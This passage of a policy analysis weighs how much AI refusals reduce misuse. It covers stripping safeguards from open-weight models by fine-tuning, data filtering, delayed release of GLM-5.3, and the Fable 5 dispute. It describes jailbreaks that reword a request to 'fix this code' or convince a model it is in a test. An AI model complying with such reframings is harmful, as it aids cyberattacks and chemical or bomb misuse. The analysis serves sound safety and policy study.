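The value of *q* also depends on the harm. A teenager with a passing idea may never look for another copy, but someone prepared to spend months making a biological weapon will, so for that person *q* is close to 1. Refusals should therefore get no credit for catastrophic harms that take sustained effort, and modest, temporary credit for impulsive or careless misuse. A hosted service that keeps the defaults and adds filters can get more credit than the weights alone, but testers would have to measure that on the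 service itself, and the hosting company can change its settings later.

Websites that distribute models could keep *q* lower by removing altered copies. Hugging Face can limit access to models that people trained for harmful purposes. GitHub, where people share software, prohibits material that directly supports illegal attacks but allows code with educational value. The removal tool's developer says he is working to keep it available if platforms start taking altered models down. A complete ban would also affect legitimate users of altered models, including security researchers and police who simulate attacks.

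### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusals are easy to remove partly because the model still contains the knowledge they block. If a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data, someone who removes the refusals gets less dangerous information from the model. They would have to train the model on the missing subject, which is harder than training it to stop refusing.

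The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study led by Kyle O'Brien, who also co-wrote the review by Casper and colleagues. According to the review, filtering the training data greatly reduced what the model knew about biological threats, and the effect lasted through thousands of steps of further training, each a small update to the weights. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

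OpenAI got a weaker result with gpt-oss, where roughly halving some of the biology data made little apparent difference, plausibly because half of a large body of text is still enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues suggest that how well the method works depends on how a developer carries it out, and complain that developers often don't report how much data they removed.

Even good filtering has limits, since the *Deep Ignorance* model could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. This matters more for a model that can search the web, because it can look up what it never learned. Casper and colleagues think a model that knows nothing about a subject may search less well, as human beginners do, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

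The thousands of training steps are also less of an obstacle than they sound, since Casper and colleagues estimate that an attacker might complete them in minutes for tens of dollars. Collecting the right training material may be harder, because a model that never learned a subject has to be taught it, not just trained to stop refusing. Nobody yet knows how much that would slow down an attacker who isn't already an expert.

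Filtering seems to work best on whole scientific fields. It has done less for narrow topics and for tendencies such as a model's willingness to refuse. It is hard to apply to cybersecurity because the same knowledge serves attack and defence. Filtering out everything useful for building exploits would probably also make the model no help to Hugging Face. Filtering is therefore not an obvious remedy for GLM-5.3, whose most worrying abilities are in cybersecurity.

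Filtering training data also disadvantages legitimate users in biology. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed many harmless documents. Kawin Ethayarajh, who teaches applied AI at the University of Chicago, told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous knowledge could be "naive" and fail to notice when someone was using it for harm.

If testers remove a model's refusals and try to teach it the subject that was filtered out of its training data, the capability results already reflect any effect of the filtering, so an assessor shouldn't credit it again.

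### Training a model to resist changes

Some researchers try to make safeguards harder to remove. One approach is unlearning, in which further training aims to suppress the model's dangerous knowledge. Another is to simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training, so that the model learns to keep its safeguards when somebody retrains it.

Casper and colleagues found that attackers have consistently undone current methods of safety training and unlearning within dozens of training steps. In tests by people other than a method's inventors, the longest resistance they know of is several hundred steps. Inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the gap may be smaller than it looks because a single step usually uses several examples. At 16 examples a step, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples. Even so, a few hundred steps takes little time on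 rented hardware.

When a method of training models to resist tampering has held up better, the model has usually lost general knowledge or fluency, which gives developers a reason not to use the method. The people who design these methods also tend to train against a narrow range of attacks. Besides fine-tuning a model, attackers can merge it with another, delete parts of it or compress it, and researchers have not yet properly tested resistant training against these changes. Casper and colleagues think that anyone with enough data and training can undo any safeguard in the weights, so resistance can at most make the work burdensome.

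Developers report very little of this work. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released between January and October 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but none mentioned training the model to resist changes. Only gpt-oss's documentation included tests of attempts to remove its safeguards. The documentation for GLM-4.5, Z.ai's model at the time, mentioned none of these measures. Developers may do more than they report, and the survey is a year old, but an assessor can't give credit for undocumented work.

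### Delaying the weights

Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but didn't release the weights until 28 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company needed time to test it and strengthen its controls. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled settings.

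Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, but it reports in its documentation that the model's hacking skills developed faster than expected, especially in the later stages of an attack. According to Z.ai's figures, reported by Cornelißen, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 for finding flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2, while its ExploitBench score more than doubled, from 24.4 to 54.4.

During a delay, testers may find uses that the developer didn't expect while it can still decide not to publish. Defenders can also use the model to find and repair flaws before attackers get it. Anthropic did this on a larger scale when it restricted Mythos Preview to vetted partners, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Z.ai claims that more than 2,400 were found with its GLM models, but it published that figure on the day it announced the delay, so none of those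 flaws were found in the two weeks that followed.

Two weeks is a short time to repair software, because someone has to write each fix and the people who run the software then have to install it. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Defenders with access to the closed models therefore have a head start, but it is getting shorter. An extra two weeks mainly helps defenders without that access, and only if Z.ai chose them as partners.

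The delay did much less for refusals. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. Altered copies followed within days, and by 8 September famesystems had reported that a start-up was selling one. Any refusal training that Z.ai added during the two weeks could help only with unaltered copies, and Anthropic's later tests found that their refusals were easy to get past too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from a newsletter by the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts Z.ai's "temporary guardrails" with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

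A developer could permanently keep some control by publishing most of a model and running the rest on its own servers, or by publishing an encrypted model that works only with the developer's help. Splitting a model slows it down because the two parts have to keep exchanging data, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing part. Encryption of this kind currently works for models with tens of millions of parameters, according to Casper and colleagues, while GLM-5.3 has 320 billion. Neither approach would be an open-weight release in the usual sense, since users couldn't run the whole model themselves.

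Z.ai could have made its delay more informative with little extra effort by trying to remove GLM-5.3's refusals before publication and reporting how long it took and what the altered model could do. If the two weeks of extra work had made removal harder, the results would have supported another delay for the next model. Otherwise, Z.ai would have found out before 28 August, while it could still withhold the weights.

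## What a refusal is worth when other models will answer

Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, anyone whom Claude or ChatGPT refused had another capable model to try. A refusal reduces harm only if the person can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Assessors can account for this by estimating marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools.

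### Two ways to use the comparison

Someone who asks the invented model plainly solves 20 of the 100 tasks, but would solve 70 if it never refused. Suppose a rival model refuses nothing and solves 50, including those 20. The person can switch to the rival and solve 50, so the invented model's refusals still keep 20 tasks out of reach. If the rival solved the same 70, the refusals would not stop anyone who knew about the rival. Refusals are therefore worth most on a model that is much more capable than every model that answers freely.

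The same comparison can make an unsafe release look harmless. A developer can defend publishing a model that solves 72 tasks and refuses none by pointing out that the rival already solves 70. That is a fair argument about this one release if the rival's weights are public, since nobody can take them back. But if ten developers in turn publish models that each solve two more tasks than the last, the number of tasks anyone can do rises from 70 to 90, even though no single release had a large marginal risk. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that later releases can't change.

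How much protection a closed model's refusals provide also depends on whether other models refuse. Suppose five companies offer equally able models, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting past each one's refusals. An attacker who tries all five has a 41% chance of getting past at least one. If one company stops refusing, that chance rises to 100%, and the other four companies' refusals no longer stop anyone who knows which model to ask.

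It can be hard to tell whether a rival would answer. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 refused more than 90% of even the harmless protein-design tasks in *RefusalBench*. Yet CBS News reported that the security company Mindgard got Kimi to produce bomb-making instructions and recipes for chemical weapons by persuading it that it was running in a test environment. Counting only models that answer plain requests will give a developer's refusals too much credit, but counting every model that somebody can jailbreak would leave almost no refusals with any credit. It would be better to compare how much the same attacker, with the same effort, could get from each model.

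### Why the US government stopped Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over a jailbreak whose importance depended on whether other models would give the same help. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then gave it open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". After several manual steps, the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Kahn (2026) points out in *'Fix this code'* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same process to look for flaws in other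 people's code.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the issue with the White House on 11 June, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback. The next day, senior officials spoke three times to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that they had misunderstood the finding. A White House official said the administration had begged Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls as a last resort. But a person familiar with Anthropic's position said the White House gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat.

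That evening, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

#### The government's case

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use Anthropic's models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But according to Bloomberg's account of the same letter, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, also in The Straits Times, he cited laws about military intelligence use without explaining why the restrictions were necessary.

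An unnamed official told Politico that the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and believed there was enough evidence of a serious vulnerability. The government hasn't published that review. Officials had reason to worry about more than Amazon's examples, because Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release.

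Some of the complaints were about Anthropic's conduct. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the concerns. Officials also accused Anthropic of releasing Fable before the government had set up the clearinghouse that could have approved it, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before the release and approved it. The two sides already distrusted each other because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

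#### Anthropic's case and outside views

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued from marginal risk, maintaining that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already in use. It added that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic later reported that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, had found the flaws described in Amazon's report when tested. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic found that every model it tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

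Most outside experts who spoke publicly agreed with Anthropic. Moussouris called finding, fixing and testing flaws the most valuable thing a model can do for defenders. Willison (2026) reports that she told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her. About 100 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris was among them, but Luta Security acknowledges that her fellow signatories hadn't read Amazon's paper. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, agreed that there had been no real jailbreak but thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down. He thinks the White House needs the power to demand this when it has a good reason.

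Anthropic's tests make it likely that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but they don't show what Fable could have found in harder code with the same request. Amazon's researchers used flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, and weaker models are more likely to find those than flaws nobody has noticed. The comparison could therefore have missed an advantage that Fable had on difficult flaws. Testers would have to give Fable and the weaker models the same "fix this code" request on code with difficult, unpublished flaws to settle the question.

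#### The return of both models

On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because the government was satisfied with who would use it. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the negotiations. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

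By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier to block Amazon's technique. But Fable sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. Unless Opus refuses, the user may get much the same answer. If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is right, the classifier, which raised extra false alarms, probably did little to reduce misuse.

The order had a similar weakness as a way to reduce risk, because it removed Fable from the market but left GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 available. Lawyers may also dispute whether export controls apply when people abroad remotely use models that stay on American servers. Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations don't cover remote access, and Reddie calls the controls a "blunt tool".

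### A scale for grading jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can already do the same | It gives expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts |
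| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how much work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily attackers can get the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

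The reviewer adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (for information only) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. If capability gain scores zero, the reviewer stops there and records CJS-0, however easy or well known the jailbreak is.

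Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

"Fix this code" would score high for discoverability because the press has published it, but by Anthropic's account its capability gain was zero or close to it, so it might rate no higher than CJS-0. That rating would depend almost entirely on which tools the reviewer counted as available. Anthropic drafted the scale weeks after a dispute in which it had argued that a jailbreak of its own model added nothing, and its comparison included its own earlier models. A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models could choose comparisons that favor it.

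Before Anthropic published the draft, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it against other developers' models. Government testers have no product to defend, although the Fable dispute suggests that they may face political pressure. CNAS would also grade whether a jailbreak works for one reply or for a long agentic task, which Anthropic's four criteria don't measure separately.

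A CJS-0 rating also doesn't mean that the output is harmless. Somebody who uses a model to find Log4Shell on an unpatched system can still break in. As more tools become able to do what a jailbreak once made possible, the jailbreak's rating will fall even if attacks become more common. The scale can help a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a regulator would also need an estimate of total risk.

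### How long open models take to catch up

Open-weight models matter most to this comparison because their developers can't withdraw them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each with a closed model that performed about as well, then counting the months between their releases.

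One test had 70 short tasks at four difficulty levels, with five attempts at each task. The other was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
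| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag applies to the best open-weight model on each test, since DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind on the network attack. AISI gives the network result less weight because it comes from fewer tests. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

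Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, was still well behind the newest closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Those models took full control of the target in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

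In The Last Ones, a test in which models attempt a multi-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, weakly defended network without human help. The best closed models completed it six or seven times in ten. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 on long attacks, but Kimi K3 had no verified solutions on a harder set of tasks.

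UK AISI and CAISI ran the closed models with their system-level safeguards off, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The comparison shows the gap in ability between the models, but an ordinary customer of a closed model would be subject to classifiers. A person who can't get past the classifiers might do better with Kimi K3, even though it is weaker.

The gap seems to have narrowed in August. According to Z.ai's figures in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 less than three months before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. On ExploitBench, though, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

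AISI had cautioned that it couldn't predict from its July estimate whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Those two models scored 57.2% and 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, so GLM-5.3 may have roughly matched them within four or five months. But Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 itself, and an independent test could give a lower result.

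### What the delay is worth

An attacker who can't get past a closed model's refusals has to wait until an open-weight model can do the same task. In cybersecurity, that wait is roughly four to seven months, which AISI describes as time for defenders to prepare.

The harm the delay prevents depends on what defenders do in that time. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and vetted defenders use it to repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month. Then 522 flaws remain if an open-weight model catches up after four months, and 321 if it takes seven. If defenders repair only 2% a month, 922 remain after four months and 868 after seven, so refusals mostly postpone the attacks.

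The delay could be shorter than the estimate, or much longer:

- An attacker with a jailbreak doesn't have to wait. UK AISI's specialists have found universal cyber jailbreaks for closed models within hours, so the four to seven months apply only to people with less skill or patience.
- A closed rival may answer first. If an equally able closed model has weaker safeguards, the delay lasts only until that model's release.
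- Someone could steal the weights, or a company could copy a closed model's abilities by training on its answers.
- Open-weight developers could stop publishing their best models, by choice or because a government forbids it. Refusals on closed models would then protect against misuse for much longer.

The estimate also covers only cybersecurity, and AISI warns against extending it to other abilities. In biology, the delay might be longer if developers filter dangerous material out of open-weight models' training data. But a delay of four to seven months may be less useful there, because defenders can repair software much faster than they can develop and distribute a vaccine.

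An open-weight model that matches a closed one in a test may still be less useful to a novice, who may lack the hardware or skill to run it. But using one through a hosting service is cheap. AISI estimates that one long run of the network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Once an open-weight model catches up, people who couldn't afford many attempts with the closed one may be able to afford them.

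### The dispute over open weights

If refusals on closed models delay misuse by only a few months, a government might want to stop developers from publishing capable models. Nvidia and the other companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights urged policymakers not to do this. According to CBS News, they acknowledged that open-weight models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that the models strengthen defence, increase transparency and help people find and repair flaws.

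Their argument that defenders need models as good as the attackers' is strongest once attackers already have such a model. Publishing another model of the same ability then adds little risk, and defenders gain a tool they can run on their own servers, as Hugging Face did in July. The argument is weaker for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability, because its release gives that ability to attackers whom closed models had refused. Vetted access to closed models can help defenders in the meantime, although many organisations don't qualify for it.

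Anthropic didn't sign, and days later Amodei rejected the claim that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. Both views could be right about different kinds of work. Researchers need access to the weights for some safety studies, including some of AISI's own, but a safeguard they develop that way can't protect a copy whose owner has removed it.

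After Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills close to the best would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the threat may be overstated, because Kimi K3 failed to take full control of any target on ExploitBench. But that result is for a different model, and Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored more than 20 points higher than Kimi K3 on the same benchmark.

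Companies on both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open-weight ones. AISI, which sells neither, concludes that open-weight models bring real benefits, and that releasing one with dangerous abilities creates a risk that nobody can reverse.
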